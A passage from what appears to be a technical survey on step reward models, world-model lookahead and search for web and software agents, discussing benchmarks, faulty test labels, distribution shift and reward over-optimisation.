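An agent can avoid these problems by predicting what an action would do instead of trying it. A program that makes such predictions is called a world model. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes the common pattern, in which the agent proposes actions, the world model predicts the consequence of each, and a judge picks the best.

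In *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) present WebDreamer, which uses a language model to propose actions, predict their results and score those results. For each action, the model writes a short description of how the page would change, then scores the predicted result as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0). WebDreamer averages over several simulations and scores per action. It then executes the best action and starts again from the real page, so a wrong prediction affects only one choice.

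Repeating the simulation and averaging the judge's scores can account for randomness in the site's replies. If the simulated site refuses a booking as often as the real one, and the judge values each page correctly, the average approaches the true step value.

| Method (GPT-4o) | VisualWebArena, self-hosted (%) | Online-Mind2Web, live (%) | Mind2Web-Live (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 17.6 | 26.0 | 20.2 |
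| Simulated lookahead | 23.6 | 37.0 | 25.0 |
| Tree search on the site | 26.2 | not possible | not possible |

Simulation completed about six fewer of the 233 VisualWebArena tasks than real tree search, but it took three to four minutes per task instead of 12 to 16. The live tests were small, so gains of 11 tasks out of 100 and 5 out of 104 are encouraging but could partly be chance. When Gu and colleagues removed the simulation and let the judge score the actions directly, most of the improvement disappeared. They also trained a 7B world model, Dreamer-7B, on 3.1 million recorded interactions, and it came within two points of GPT-4o on all three benchmarks.

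#### Errors in the predictions

WebDreamer performed best when it simulated one step ahead, and its performance fell with two and three steps. In longer simulations, the model proposed actions that suited the task but were not available on the predicted page. Every path then seemed to lead towards success, so the judge could no longer distinguish between them.

In *Web Agents with World Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested how well language models predict the page an action leads to. Each model read the current page and an action, then chose between the real next page and a similar page from the same run. Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 55%, barely better than guessing. But showing GPT-4o the real page that each action led to raised its accuracy at picking the right action among ten from 53% to 73%.

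They therefore trained an 8B world model on 14,000 steps recorded on the WebArena sites. It predicts only the changes to a page, because most of the page stays the same after a click. On WebArena, choosing actions with this model raised GPT-4o's success rate from 12.8% to 16.6%, while tree search on the real site raised it from 15.0% to 19.2%. In a separate test with GPT-4o-mini on 200 tasks, the agent completed 44 with simulated pages and 36 when the judge saw only the current page and the action. It completed only 29 when the world model predicted the whole page instead of the changes.

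The researchers also sorted 50 wrong predictions by type:

| Type of error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invented content | 42% | Products that the shop doesn't sell |
| Misunderstood page elements | 26% | Expecting correct search results although old text was still in the search box |
| Too general | 24% | "A comprehensive layout" of functions, with no details |
| Other | 8% | Skipping the next page and describing a later one |

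Invented content is a particular problem for actions that gather information. A world model can predict that a click will open the restaurant's calendar, but without access to the database it cannot determine which times are free. If it lists Friday at seven as available, the judge receives favorable information that is made up. The simulation can usefully predict what kind of information a page will contain, but the agent still has to open the real calendar to get that information.

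#### Good predictions are not enough

In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave agents a simulator that made no prediction errors, because it was an exact copy of the current environment. The agent could try an action there before taking it. The tasks were indoor navigation, robot manipulation and two grid games. Most of the nine models still did worse on average with the simulator, with the GPT-5 family as the exception. Some models almost never used it, and others misread or ignored what it returned.

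The two tests required different things of the model, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the 20-point gain that Chae and colleagues measured. Chae and colleagues gave GPT-4o the result of every candidate and asked it to choose one. Qian and colleagues' models had to decide when to simulate, which action to try and how to use the result. This suggests that a web agent would do better with a fixed procedure that simulates every proposal than by choosing when to call the simulator. The evidence is indirect, since none of Qian and colleagues' tasks took place on websites.

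*WebWorld* (2026) tested the fixed procedure with a newer world model on MiniWoB, a set of small web tasks. That model's predictions led to better results than GPT-5's, and comparing predicted pages in pairs worked much better than scoring them one at a time. Full tree search inside the simulation added little. The paper concludes that world models are more useful for producing training data than for choosing actions during a task. *Seer* (2026) still gives research agents lookahead during the task, but its simulator predicts the response to a single tool call instead of modelling a whole environment.

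*WebSynthesis* (2025) had already used a simulated site to generate training data. It runs a complete tree search there, with a reward model scoring the predicted pages, and sends no requests to a real site. To keep the tree consistent, it stores each predicted page and reuses it whenever the search reaches the same address again. On a booking site, this would repeat the problem with Agent Q's fixed pages, because one predicted acceptance or refusal would decide the result for every run through that address. This is easier to fix in a simulation than on a live site, because the program can build many separate trees, each with its own reply, and average the request's value across them before creating any preference pairs.

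## Software work, where code can be run and states restored

A software agent usually works inside a container, an isolated computer environment with its own files, programs and settings. It reads a report of a problem, searches the repository, which holds the project's code and related files, edits the code, runs tests and submits its changes as a patch. The patch is then graded using further tests that the agent doesn't see. No other user can change anything in the container, so developers can repeat a step many times at little risk to anyone outside it. Running the code can also show whether an edit worked long before the task ends.

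### What a copy of a container restores

If an agent could repair a function in two ways, developers can copy the container, apply one edit in each copy and let the agent finish the task in both. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) derives step rewards this way, running selected alternative actions instead of training a model to predict their outcomes.

A container's files are easy to copy, but any programs running in it are harder to save and restore. Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents*, explain why the tools for doing so are unreliable. They can lose memory that several programs share, and a restored program may lose its link to the program that started it. The alternative is to start a fresh container and repeat every command, which is slow if the commands include long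 test runs. It can also produce a different state, because results may depend on the clock, the order in which processes run, or an outside server. For example, a command that installs the latest version of a package may install a different version next week.

Replaying commands still works well enough for many tasks. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) reports 2,549 replays of agents' recorded commands in fresh environments on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Of these, 2,498 (98%) produced valid labels. The restored states may not have been identical to the originals, but many differences, such as a new timestamp on a file, don't affect the grade.

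Copying a container after a chance event, such as a failed download, means that every run started from the copy has the same result for that event, just as on the booking site.

### Unread files and tests along the way

Even in a copied container, there are files the agent hasn't read, so it may not know which other parts of the program depend on a function it is about to change. It can usually find out by opening more files, whereas the booking agent could never open the restaurant's database. *DEEPREPOQA* (Peng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tree search that answers questions about repositories and uses a language model to point out unread code. One of their questions is how the documentation tool Sphinx implements an extension. The search has found the main classes but not the setup function, where such extensions normally register themselves, so the model flags that function for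 inspection.

*SWE-MILE* (2026) tracks how much of the relevant files the agent has seen and how many tests pass, and bases each step's reward on the change in a weighted sum of the two. A separate check runs the tests after each step that changes the repository. Opening a relevant file earns credit even though it repairs nothing, but reopening it earns none.

Test results partway through a task can be a poor measure of a step's value. Suppose an agent renames a function in one step and updates the code that uses it in the next. The first edit breaks 4 of 20 tests, and the second makes them pass again. A score based on the share of passing tests falls by 0.2 and then rises by 0.2, even if the rename was the right way to begin. The rename has a high step value if the agent reliably makes the second edit.

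Han, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-TRACE*, combine several kinds of evidence when they produce training runs. They insert bugs into working repositories, so they know which tests matter and roughly what the repair should look like. At each step, their program tries several candidate actions in separate branches of the environment and scores them with

$$S = \lambda_1\Delta_{\text{test}} + \lambda_2\Delta_{\text{scope}} + \lambda_3\Delta_{\text{patch}} + \lambda_4\Delta_{\text{info}} - \lambda_5 C_{\text{tok}} - \lambda_6 C_{\text{red}}.$$

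The first four terms reward better test results, movement towards the relevant functions, similarity to the known repair, and useful debugging information. The last two penalise long outputs and repeated work. The fourth term can reward an action for reading an error log, but the third can penalise a valid repair that differs from the known one. An agent working on a real issue can't use this score because nobody knows the repair yet.

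### SWE-Search and its written feedback

*SWE-Search* (Antoniades, Örwall and colleagues, 2024) applies tree search to software agents. It stores the state of the code in a Git-like structure so the search can return to an earlier version. The agent can run the repository's existing tests and write new ones, but it doesn't see the tests that decide whether an issue is resolved.

A language model acts as the value function. It reads the run so far, including test results, and produces both a score $V$ and a written explanation. The search then expands the action with the highest value of

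$$V + b_0\,\sqrt{\frac{\log N_{\text{page}}}{N_{\text{action}}}} + b_1 \exp\big(-b_2\,(d-1)\big) - b_3\, d^{1/2}.$$

Here $N_{\text{page}}$ counts visits to the current state of the code, $N_{\text{action}}$ counts how often the search has tried the action there, and the $b$'s are constants. The second term favours rarely tried actions, as in Agent Q. The last two terms depend on $d$, the depth in the tree. They encourage the search to try different approaches near the start and discourage it from following one path indefinitely.

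When the search goes back to try another action, the agent receives the value function's explanation from its earlier attempt. In one example, the agent edited the mathematics library SymPy, saw its tests pass and stopped. The value function gave this a low score because the tests might have missed some cases. Given that feedback, the agent wrote new tests, which failed, and then corrected the code. Such feedback is more useful here than on a booking site because a case missing from the code is still missing when the agent returns to the earlier version, while a restaurant that refused a booking once might accept it on another try.

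The value function needed different instructions for searching, planning and editing. Without them, it gave low scores to actions that found the right file, much like the web judges that undervalued information gathering.

Antoniades and colleagues tested the system on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real issues from the code-hosting site GitHub, with models from 2024.

| Model | Without search (%) | With search (%) | Gain (points) |
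|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.7 | 31.0 | 5.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.0 | 17.0 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 18.0 | 24.7 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 16.3 | 21.0 | 4.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.6 | 17.7 | 4.1 |

The reported average improvement of 23% comes from dividing each gain by the new success rate. Dividing by the original rate, the usual method, gives about 30%. The average gain is 5 percentage points, or 15 issues. Each gain is between 1.4 and 2 standard errors if the results are independent, but all five are in the same direction. The search could use up to 100 iterations per issue, so extra computation may explain part of the improvement.

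When the search's final solutions included a correct patch, the value function ranked it first 73% of the time. A debate between language models over the same solutions raised this to 84%.

### Choosing each command before it runs

Zainullina and colleagues avoided restoring containers by training a critic to score proposed actions before the agent runs one. They trained it on 80,000 successful and failed runs from several versions of their agent. Because step values depend on the agent, the critic's input includes the agent version.

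The critic was tested on 50 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. With four proposals per step, it raised the success rate of an agent based on Qwen2.5-72B from 16.2% to 26.8%. Choosing among five finished runs gave 27.2%, and combining the two methods gave 36.5%. The critic also raised GPT-4o's rate from 22.0% to 27.2%, although its training data included no GPT-4o runs. Most of the single-run tests were repeated ten times, and the Qwen agent's gain is well outside the variation between runs, but 50 issues are a small sample of software work.

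The best training labels mixed final grades with the critic's own predictions for later steps ($\lambda = 0.7$). They worked better than final grades alone ($\lambda = 1$) or one-step-ahead labels ($\lambda = 0$). Discounting later rewards less also helped. Runs became longer, and the agent was less likely to skip reproducing the problem or testing its repair. However, the critic gave higher scores to failed runs when it had chosen their actions, which suggests that selection favoured actions the critic overrated.

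#### A strong general model as the judge

A general language model can choose among candidate commands without special training. Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, had one model propose four or eight commands at every turn and a stronger model, the judge, pick one. The proposing agents were Qwen3.6-35B and K2-Horizon-375B, and the judges were Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The agents made four attempts at each of 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1. The results below are averages over the two judges, with ranges where the judges differed.

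| Agent | Proposals | Passed (%) | Wrong submission (%) | Out of context (%) | Turns | Output tokens, relative to one proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon | 1 | 73.3 | 20.2 | 4.2 | 70 | 1 |
| K2-Horizon | 4 | 77.9 | 19.5 | 1.1 | 41 | 3.6–3.9 |
| K2-Horizon | 8 | 76.7 | 20.9 | 0.1 | 34–37 | 5.6–6.3 |
| Qwen3.6 | 1 | 47.5 | 44.9 | 5.3 | 65 | 1 |
| Qwen3.6 | 4 | 52.8 | 38.5 | 6.0 | 40 | 5.2–5.7 |
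| Qwen3.6 | 8 | 55.2 | 34.6 | 5.9 | 34 | 8.2–8.7 |

"Out of context" means the run became too long for the model to process. Guidance nearly eliminated this problem for K2-Horizon but left its rate of wrong submissions almost unchanged, while the weaker Qwen agent submitted fewer wrong solutions with guidance. The judges preferred edits, tests and commands that combined several operations, and they chose fewer commands that only read files. Both agents also repeated failed commands less often, even in runs that failed.

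The judge in this test, Kimi K3, was a better agent than the one it guided. Bhandari and colleagues cite public results of about 88% for Kimi K3 on its own, though with different agent software. Someone who can afford to call Kimi K3 at every turn might do better by letting it carry out the task. The token counts also leave out what the models read. Since the judge reads the run at every turn, the ratios for full cost could differ considerably from those in the table.

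Prompt design also matters. *Mid-Harness* (2026) shuffles the proposals, hides their sources and tells the judge not to accept a claim of completion while work remains. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) aims to reduce computation by having a 4B model score the agent's initial proposal first. If the score is high, the agent runs the action immediately. Otherwise, the agent generates alternatives and the same model chooses among them.

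#### Checking finished runs

A judge that can gather evidence may also be better at choosing among finished runs. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) compared an evidence-gathering agent with a judge that read only the transcripts, using GPT-5.6 Luna for both. Each picked one of five runs for every Terminal-Bench task. The agent picked a successful run for 80 of the 89 tasks and the transcript judge for 74. Only 36 tasks had both successful and failed runs, and on these the agent picked a successful run for 30 and the transcript judge for 24. A different transcript judge, based on a DeepSeek model's probabilities, reached about 78 of 89, so the advantage of gathering evidence is plausible but not yet large.

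*SWE-Critix* (2026) trains a verifier for coding runs mainly by rewarding verdicts that agree with unit tests. The verifier was right on 78% of the 11,872 runs in one part of its test data and 62% of the 5,846 in another, where always giving the more common verdict would have been right 68% of the time.

### Errors without an error message

Running code doesn't reveal every mistake. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* gives the example of an agent that has to draw a 5.5 km risk zone around proposed roads. Its program runs and reports that it saved the map, but the zone is missing from the image. The paper calls this a silent error. A reward model that reads only the code and the success message can easily miss it.

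Other errors are less harmful than they look. An agent may guess a column name in a data file, receive an error message and then look up the correct name. Existing reward models gave low scores to many such trial steps even when the run ended with the right answer.

The paper's own model, DataPRM, has 4 billion parameters and works as an agent. It can run code to inspect intermediate results, and it can query tools about images and documents. It gives a score of 1 to a correct step, 0 to an error from which the run can't recover, and 0.5 to a correctable error that produces useful feedback.

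To make the training data, the researchers sampled four runs per task and kept the task only if the final answers were not all the same. A language model annotated the steps and described the errors. The researchers then merged similar error types, and human experts checked the explanations for these types. DeepSeek-V3.2 assigned the final labels, using these explanations as examples. In 100 spot checks, its labels agreed with human judgement 86% of the time. The dataset has more than 7,000 examples.

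The main test used DABStep, a benchmark of data-analysis questions. Each method chose among $N$ finished runs by Qwen3-235B.

| Method | N = 4 (%) | N = 8 (%) | N = 16 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 34.7 | 37.1 | 38.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 30.2 | 31.3 | 29.1 |
| Qwen3-235B judging its own runs | 35.6 | 37.6 | 39.8 |
| DataPRM | 37.1 | 39.8 | 40.9 |

The reward model for mathematics did worse than a simple vote, and giving it more runs didn't reliably help. DataPRM had the best results, but its lead over the vote at $N = 16$ was only 13 questions, assuming the test had 450 questions, as the percentages suggest. That lead is less than one standard error if the results are independent. On the 78 tasks from ScienceAgentBench, DataPRM solved 20 and the vote solved 18. The paper's headline gains of 7.21% and 11.28% are improvements to the policy model, not DataPRM's lead over voting.

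The evidence for the separate design choices is weaker still. Without the middle score, DataPRM answered five fewer DABStep questions at $N = 16$, and a version that also could not run code answered another four fewer. Each DataPRM check used about 21,500 tokens, three times as many as GenPRM, a reward model that only reads the run. In reinforcement learning, an agent trained partly on DataPRM's scores outperformed one trained on outcomes alone, reaching 78.7% on DABench and 64.8% on TableBench.

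Averaging step scores can hide a fatal error when harmless trial steps get a middle score. For example, one ten-step run might contain two trial steps scored 0.5, and another a single fatal error scored 0. If all other steps score 1, both runs average 0.9, although only the first can succeed. The averages differ only if the verifier also gives low scores to later steps that rely on the error. A step value would already include the chance of recovery, which may be close to 1 for a mistyped column name and much lower for a misunderstood file format.

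### When a correct patch fails the test

Many of these models get their labels from test results, so a faulty test can corrupt their training data. Han and colleagues describe flaky tests, which pass or fail inconsistently, and incomplete tests, which accept patches that don't solve the problem. A test can also check for behavior that the issue doesn't specify.

Suppose a program crashes when a date is empty, and the issue asks for a clear error message instead. The agent writes a correct patch with the message "date is empty", but the hidden test passes only if the message is "empty date". The agent has no reason to change its wording once it has written the patch. Assume one in five correct patches uses the expected words and every wrong patch fails the test. In the table below, the true step value is the chance that the agent submits a patch that resolves the issue. The last column averages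 the test results of many runs that continue from each step.

| Step | True step value | Label from this run | Average label over many runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the crash | 0.50 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Read the date function | 0.70 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Write the correct patch | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Run the visible tests | 0.98 | 0 | 0 |
| Submit | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

The single run labels all five good steps as failures. Averaging more runs restores some value to the first two steps, but it doesn't help the patch. The patch should raise the predicted success by 0.25, but when the test determines success, the patch lowers it by 0.14. A method that learns from changes between steps will therefore treat the correct patch as the mistake that made the run fail. An equally good patch with the expected wording would keep its value of 0.95, so pairing the two patches would teach the reward model to prefer certain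 words, though nothing in the issue supports that preference.

Across many tasks, the damage depends on which patches the tests misjudge. Let $q$ be the true step value, $\alpha$ the share of correct patches that the tests reject, and $\beta$ the share of wrong patches that they accept. The average label is

$$q' = (1-\alpha)\,q + \beta\,(1-q) = \beta + (1-\alpha-\beta)\,q.$$

If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the same for all actions and add up to less than 1, the labels still rank the actions correctly, but the differences between them shrink. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a true difference of 0.10 becomes 0.07, and detecting it takes roughly twice as many rollouts.

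The ranking of two edits can reverse if the tests reject correct patches more often after one edit than after the other. Suppose a careful edit leads to a correct patch 80% of the time, but the tests reject half of those correct patches because of their wording. A cruder edit leads to a correct patch 50% of the time, and the tests accept all of its correct patches. If the tests never accept an incorrect patch, the average label is 0.40 for the careful edit and 0.50 for the cruder one, so the worse edit gets the higher score.

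Flaky tests are easier to deal with, because developers can rerun them on the finished patch without repeating the agent's work. If a test wrongly fails 10% of the time, three independent runs will all fail only once in a thousand cases. But accepting a patch that passes any one of the three runs can also let through a patch that works only sometimes. A patch that fails 30% of the time has a 97% chance of passing at least once. Developers therefore need to find out whether the test or the patch causes the variation, for example by running the same test on a solution known to be correct.

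Han and colleagues remove training tasks whose failures are not repeatable. This filter would keep the task with the "empty date" test, because that test fails the same way every time. Their training reward also scores every run that passes the tests above every run that fails, since failed runs score between 0 and $1-\gamma$ and passing runs between $\gamma$ and 1, with $\gamma$ above 0.5. If $\gamma$ is 0.7, a correct patch that a faulty test rejects can score at most 0.3, however well the agent worked, while a wrong patch that passes scores at least 0.7.

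Developers can look for such cases by collecting patches that fail the same test but pass all the others. A reviewer can then compare that test with the issue. If the test requires a detail the issue doesn't state, the safest course is to correct the test, regrade the stored patches, and then recalculate the step labels. Changing only the run's final label would leave the earlier averages wrong.

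## Pages and states the reward model has not seen

Even if every training label is right, a step reward model can fail when the pages and histories it scores differ from those it learned from, a difference called distribution shift. Training the agent can cause this shift. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, explains that the reward model predicts preferences well on outputs from the policy that supplied its training data, but less well on outputs from the policy trained against it. Web agents also reach unfamiliar states in other ways.

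### Four causes of shift

| Cause | Example on a booking site | Data that would cover it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent improves | It now books through the calendar, which its earlier version avoided | New runs by the improved agent |
| A search tries unusual branches | It opens the gift voucher page, which the agent almost never does | Runs that begin with rarely chosen actions |
| The site is new or redesigned | The "Reserve" button now leads to a waiting list | Runs or demonstrations on that site |
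| A mistake takes the agent off course | It has selected Saturday instead of Friday and is about to confirm | Runs that contain the mistake and attempts to correct it |

When the agent improves, old scores also become wrong on familiar pages. If the agent learns to handle calendars better, the value of opening the calendar may rise from 0.70 to 0.85, but the old reward model will still predict 0.70.

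A new agent may also write differently. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026), which studies written reasoning, warns that a reward model may rank answers in a familiar style reasonably well but fail to check individual steps when the format changes. WebArbiter reads the reasoning attached to each proposed action, so replacing the agent changes the reward model's input even if the new agent clicks the same button. *From Trajectories to Grounded Preferences* leaves this reasoning out of its training pairs, partly because the style could reveal which action is preferred.

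Search also requires the reward model to score actions the agent did not take, and a recorded run contains only the actions it took. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* partly fills this gap by merging recorded runs that passed through the same page on the WebArena sites. The 2,839 runs yielded 7,730 decision points, each with several recorded actions and the page each action led to. This method works only if pages recur exactly, and it cannot add actions that no run contains. The held-out test pages come from the same five sites as the training pages, so the test covers new branches but not new sites.

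### How small departures add up

Suppose the agent has a 5% chance at each step of moving from a familiar state to an unfamiliar one. The probability that it stays in familiar states for 14 steps, about the length of a booking task in Agent Q, is $0.95^{14} = 0.49$, so about half of the runs reach an unfamiliar state by the end.

| | Actions taken in unfamiliar states, 14-step run | 28-step run |
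|---|---|---|
| The agent never finds its way back | 3.8 | 12.8 |
| It has a 50% chance of returning at each step | 1.1 | 2.4 |

Doubling the length of the run more than triples the number of actions in unfamiliar states if the agent cannot recover from its mistakes, but only roughly doubles it if the agent can. Recovery therefore also leaves the reward model with fewer unfamiliar states to score.

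*PRO-CUA* cites Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) for this compounding effect. An agent trained to imitate an expert has no example to follow once a mistake takes it to a state the expert never visited, so its total error can grow with the square of the task length. In their remedy, DAgger, the learner acts, the expert shows what to do in the states the learner reaches, and the learner trains on all the data collected so far.

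A step reward model has the same problem, but its errors also affect which state comes next. If it overrates a wrong click, the agent makes that click and may reach a page where the scores are even less reliable.

### Why the highest score tends to be too high

Suppose the agent proposes 16 equally good actions, and the reward model's scores have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The errors average zero, but the highest of the 16 scores is on average 0.18 above the true value. The excess is 0.10 with four candidates and 0.23 with 64. This overestimate doesn't make the choice worse, because all the actions are equally good.

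Harm can result if the reward model makes larger errors on unfamiliar actions than on familiar ones. Suppose familiar actions are worth 0.70 and their scores have errors of 0.05, while unfamiliar actions are worth 0.50 and their scores have errors of 0.20.

| Candidates | Unfamiliar action wins | Average winning score | True success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of each | 17% | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Eight of each | 52% | 0.83 | 0.60 |

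The reward model is right on average about every action, yet adding candidates raises the winning score and lowers the success rate. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this problem, called over-optimisation, occurs in both reinforcement learning and Best-of-N selection. It cites Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), who found that optimising against an imperfect reward model can eventually lower quality as judged by a stronger reward model.

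Training the agent can amplify a single error much further. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026), also about reasoning tasks, points to Choudhury's policy update, which multiplies each action's old probability by $e^{Q_\phi/\beta}$. Suppose the agent chooses a bad action 2% of the time. The action's true value is 0.30 but the model scores it at 0.90, while every other action has a true value and a score of 0.70. With $\beta = 0.1$, the bad action's probability rises to 13%. With $\beta = 0.05$, it rises to 53%, which raises the average score from 0.70 to 0.81 but lowers the true success rate from 0.69 to 0.49.

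Underrating a rare action does much less harm here. If the model scores the action 0.2 too low, the agent's probability of choosing it falls from 2% to 0.3% with $\beta = 0.1$, and the agent still has other actions worth 0.70. Underrating matters more if the rare action is the only way to recover from a mistake.

### Choudhury's over-optimisation experiment

Choudhury observed over-optimisation in ALFWorld with a reward model trained on 10,000 rollouts. After 400 steps of training against this model, the agent's success rate began to fall, from 82% to 70%, while the average score the reward model gave on validation data kept rising. If the success rates come from the 134 test games, the fall amounts to 16 games, a little over two standard errors.

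Choudhury names two possible causes of this fall. The policy may have moved too far from the rollouts on which the reward model was trained, or there may have been too few of those rollouts. The training procedure penalised movement away from the previous policy, but this limits drift without eliminating it, so the experiment doesn't rule out the first cause. Choudhury also investigated the number of rollouts, but the paper reports the fall only for the model trained on 10,000, so it does not show how much 70,000 would have helped.

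Choudhury also trained several reward models on different parts of the data, hoping to reveal the problem, but all of their scores kept rising. The models probably had the same blind spots, since splitting one dataset does not add states that the earlier policy never visited. The paper does not report whether the models disagreed more as training continued, which could be a useful warning even when every score rises.

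Choudhury considers it an open question how to detect over-optimisation without measuring success. To detect a fall in the success rate from 82% to 70% at two standard errors, a developer would need about 100 games before and 100 after. Running that many is easy in a text game but not on a site where each success makes a real reservation. *From Approximation to Emergence* also recommends less demanding checks, including measuring the accuracy of predictions on held-out comparisons and inspecting the examples with extreme scores. Reading the 50 highest-scoring actions could expose a crude loophole, but not a hidden fact about the site.

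#### Starting from an expert's states

In another experiment, Choudhury changed the situations in which the agent practised by taking half of the stored histories for the policy update from the agent's own runs and half from the expert used for InversePRM. The starting policy and the reward model stayed the same. Success peaked at 82%, compared with 73.9% when all the histories came from the agent. The difference is about 11 of 134 games, or 1.6 standard errors if the results are independent.

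The reward model learned from the weaker agent's runs and then scored actions in the expert's states, but this shift was probably mild. The weaker agent already succeeded in 65% of games, so its runs must have included many of the situations an expert reaches, such as holding a heated mug in front of the right cabinet. If a reward model learns from an agent that almost never completes a task, the expert's later states would be new to it, and its scores there could be much worse.

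In a third version, Choudhury prompted the agent to think of possible strategies and explore them, then removed that request from the training examples. The agent proposed more varied actions and reached 84% without any expert states, so the earlier gain doesn't show that expert states are necessary.

### How well scores carry over to new sites

Mind2Web sorts its test data into new tasks on known websites, new websites in known domains, and new domains. WebPRMBench contains 142, 148 and 417 steps of these types, respectively, but Zhang and colleagues report only a combined result. The *Web-Shepherd* paper reports separate results for each type, using its 8B model on its own benchmark with checklists supplied. The table shows the share of tasks in which the model ranked the human's action first at every step. The task counts are inferred from the percentages.

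| Test data | Tasks fully correct | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks | 57.5% (23 of 40) | 88.3 |
| New websites | 51.3% (20 of 39) | 87.9 |
| New domains | 61.2% (74 of 121) | 91.3 |

Accuracy does not fall steadily as the data become less familiar, and the differences are within the margin of error. But "new" here means absent from Mind2Web's training set, not from Web-Shepherd's. Examples in *From Trajectories to Grounded Preferences* show that the 50 websites in Web-Shepherd's training collection include SoundCloud and Rotten Tomatoes, which also appear in WebPRMBench. Some tests on "new" websites may therefore use sites the reward model saw in training.

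*Guiding VLM Agents with Process Rewards at Inference Time for GUI Navigation* (2025) measured how much a step reward model improved an agent on the same three types of data. The share of correct steps rose from 47.1% to 49.2% overall, with gains of 1.3 points on new tasks, 4.1 on new websites and 0.3 on new domains. Here too, the gain did not shrink steadily with novelty, since it was larger on new websites than on new tasks.

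The effect is clearer across the four environments in WebPRMBench. The training pairs for both WebArbiter and Web-Shepherd came from Mind2Web. The table gives the percentage of states in which each judge chose the correct action out of five.

| Judge | Mind2Web | WebArena | AssistantBench | WorkArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompting only | 39.2 | 42.8 | 53.3 | 35.9 |
| The same model after reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | 35.8 | 33.6 | 37.9 |
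| WebArbiter 7B | 89.5 | 68.7 | 70.0 | 70.2 |
| Web-Shepherd 8B | 73.7 | 43.9 | 30.0 | 25.5 |
| GPT-5, prompting only | 62.4 | 71.6 | 63.3 | 64.6 |

WebArbiter's training raised accuracy by 50 points on Mind2Web and by 17 to 34 points elsewhere, so a good part of what it learned carries over. Reinforcement learning alone raised accuracy by 47 points on Mind2Web, but elsewhere the change ranged from a loss of 20 points to a gain of 2. GPT-5 scored lowest on Mind2Web, so the other environments are not simply harder. A developer who tested only on Mind2Web would have seen little difference between WebArbiter and the model trained with reinforcement learning alone, which had learned almost nothing useful for other sites.

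#### Shortcuts in the training pairs

The rejected actions in the training data may be part of the explanation. *From Trajectories to Grounded Preferences* examined WebArbiter's training pairs and found that only 24.19% compare two actions of the same type on elements that exist on the page. In many of the other pairs, the rejected action refers to a missing element or is of a different type from the preferred one, such as typing instead of clicking. A reward model can learn to reject such actions without understanding the task, but this is little help when it has to compare five valid clicks on a new site.

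SurfPRM, the reward model from the same paper, was trained on harder pairs. Its developers combined 854 successful runs into a graph of each site's elements, then used the graph to find plausible but wrong actions available on the current page. One example is a link to the 1984 film *Dune* when the user wants the 2021 version. The share of pairs with two real elements and the same action type rose to 74.60%.

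Some of these labels may be wrong. A teacher model judged each pair five times, and the developers discarded a pair only if the teacher contradicted the label every time. This removed 179 of 10,000 pairs. But the filter would remove only about 3% of pairs in which the supposedly wrong action is as good as the preferred one and the teacher chooses at random.

SurfPRM's evaluation leaves out Mind2Web to test only unseen environments. The published 8B version of WebArbiter averages 70.8% on the other three environments, which is a fairer comparison for SurfPRM's 68.3% than WebArbiter's 76.7% average over all four. SurfPRM still scores lower, but by 2.5 points rather than the 8.4 in the earlier comparison.

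Agents can also carry improvements over to new sites. *OpAgent* tested its trained agent on 87 websites outside the training data, where it averaged 1.55 points higher than the baseline, Qwen2.5-VL-72B. This tests the agent's behaviour, not the accuracy of its step scores on those sites.

### States that only failed runs reach

WebPRMBench takes its states from the shortest successful runs, so it tests whether a reward model can pick the next step of a good run on an unfamiliar site. It does not test whether the model can pick an action that corrects a run after the agent has gone wrong.

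Suppose the agent should book a table for Friday but has selected Saturday. The confirmation page displays Saturday, and the agent can either change the date or press "Reserve". In the successful runs used for training, the demonstrator always pressed "Reserve" on this page because the date was right. A reward model that has learned to associate the page with that button may confidently score it above changing the date. Although the page appeared many times in the training data, it never appeared with an instruction that contradicted the date shown.

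Much of the training data has the same gap. WebArbiter and Web-Shepherd learned from expert demonstrations, and SurfPRM learned from successful runs. The data includes rejected actions as examples of mistakes, but no training history continues from one. *Guiding VLM Agents with Process Rewards at Inference Time for GUI Navigation* also supplies the correct action history at every step of its Mind2Web test.

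There is some evidence that the scores remain informative after an error. The *Web-Shepherd* paper plots the model's scores over 30 successful and 30 failed runs. They rose steadily in the successful runs and stayed fairly flat in the failed ones, so a flat curve could be a sign that a run is in trouble. But it doesn't show whether the model would rank a correction above another wrong action, which is what the agent needs.

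CUARewardBench includes steps from failed desktop runs, but its judges also see the screen after the action. A test of recovery for web agents could stop failed runs just after the first mistake and offer five possible actions, one of which repairs the damage. Researchers would need to vary the number of steps since the mistake, because a wrong date is easier to notice on the page where the agent entered it than ten steps later.

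### Remedies and their limits

#### Staying close to the last policy

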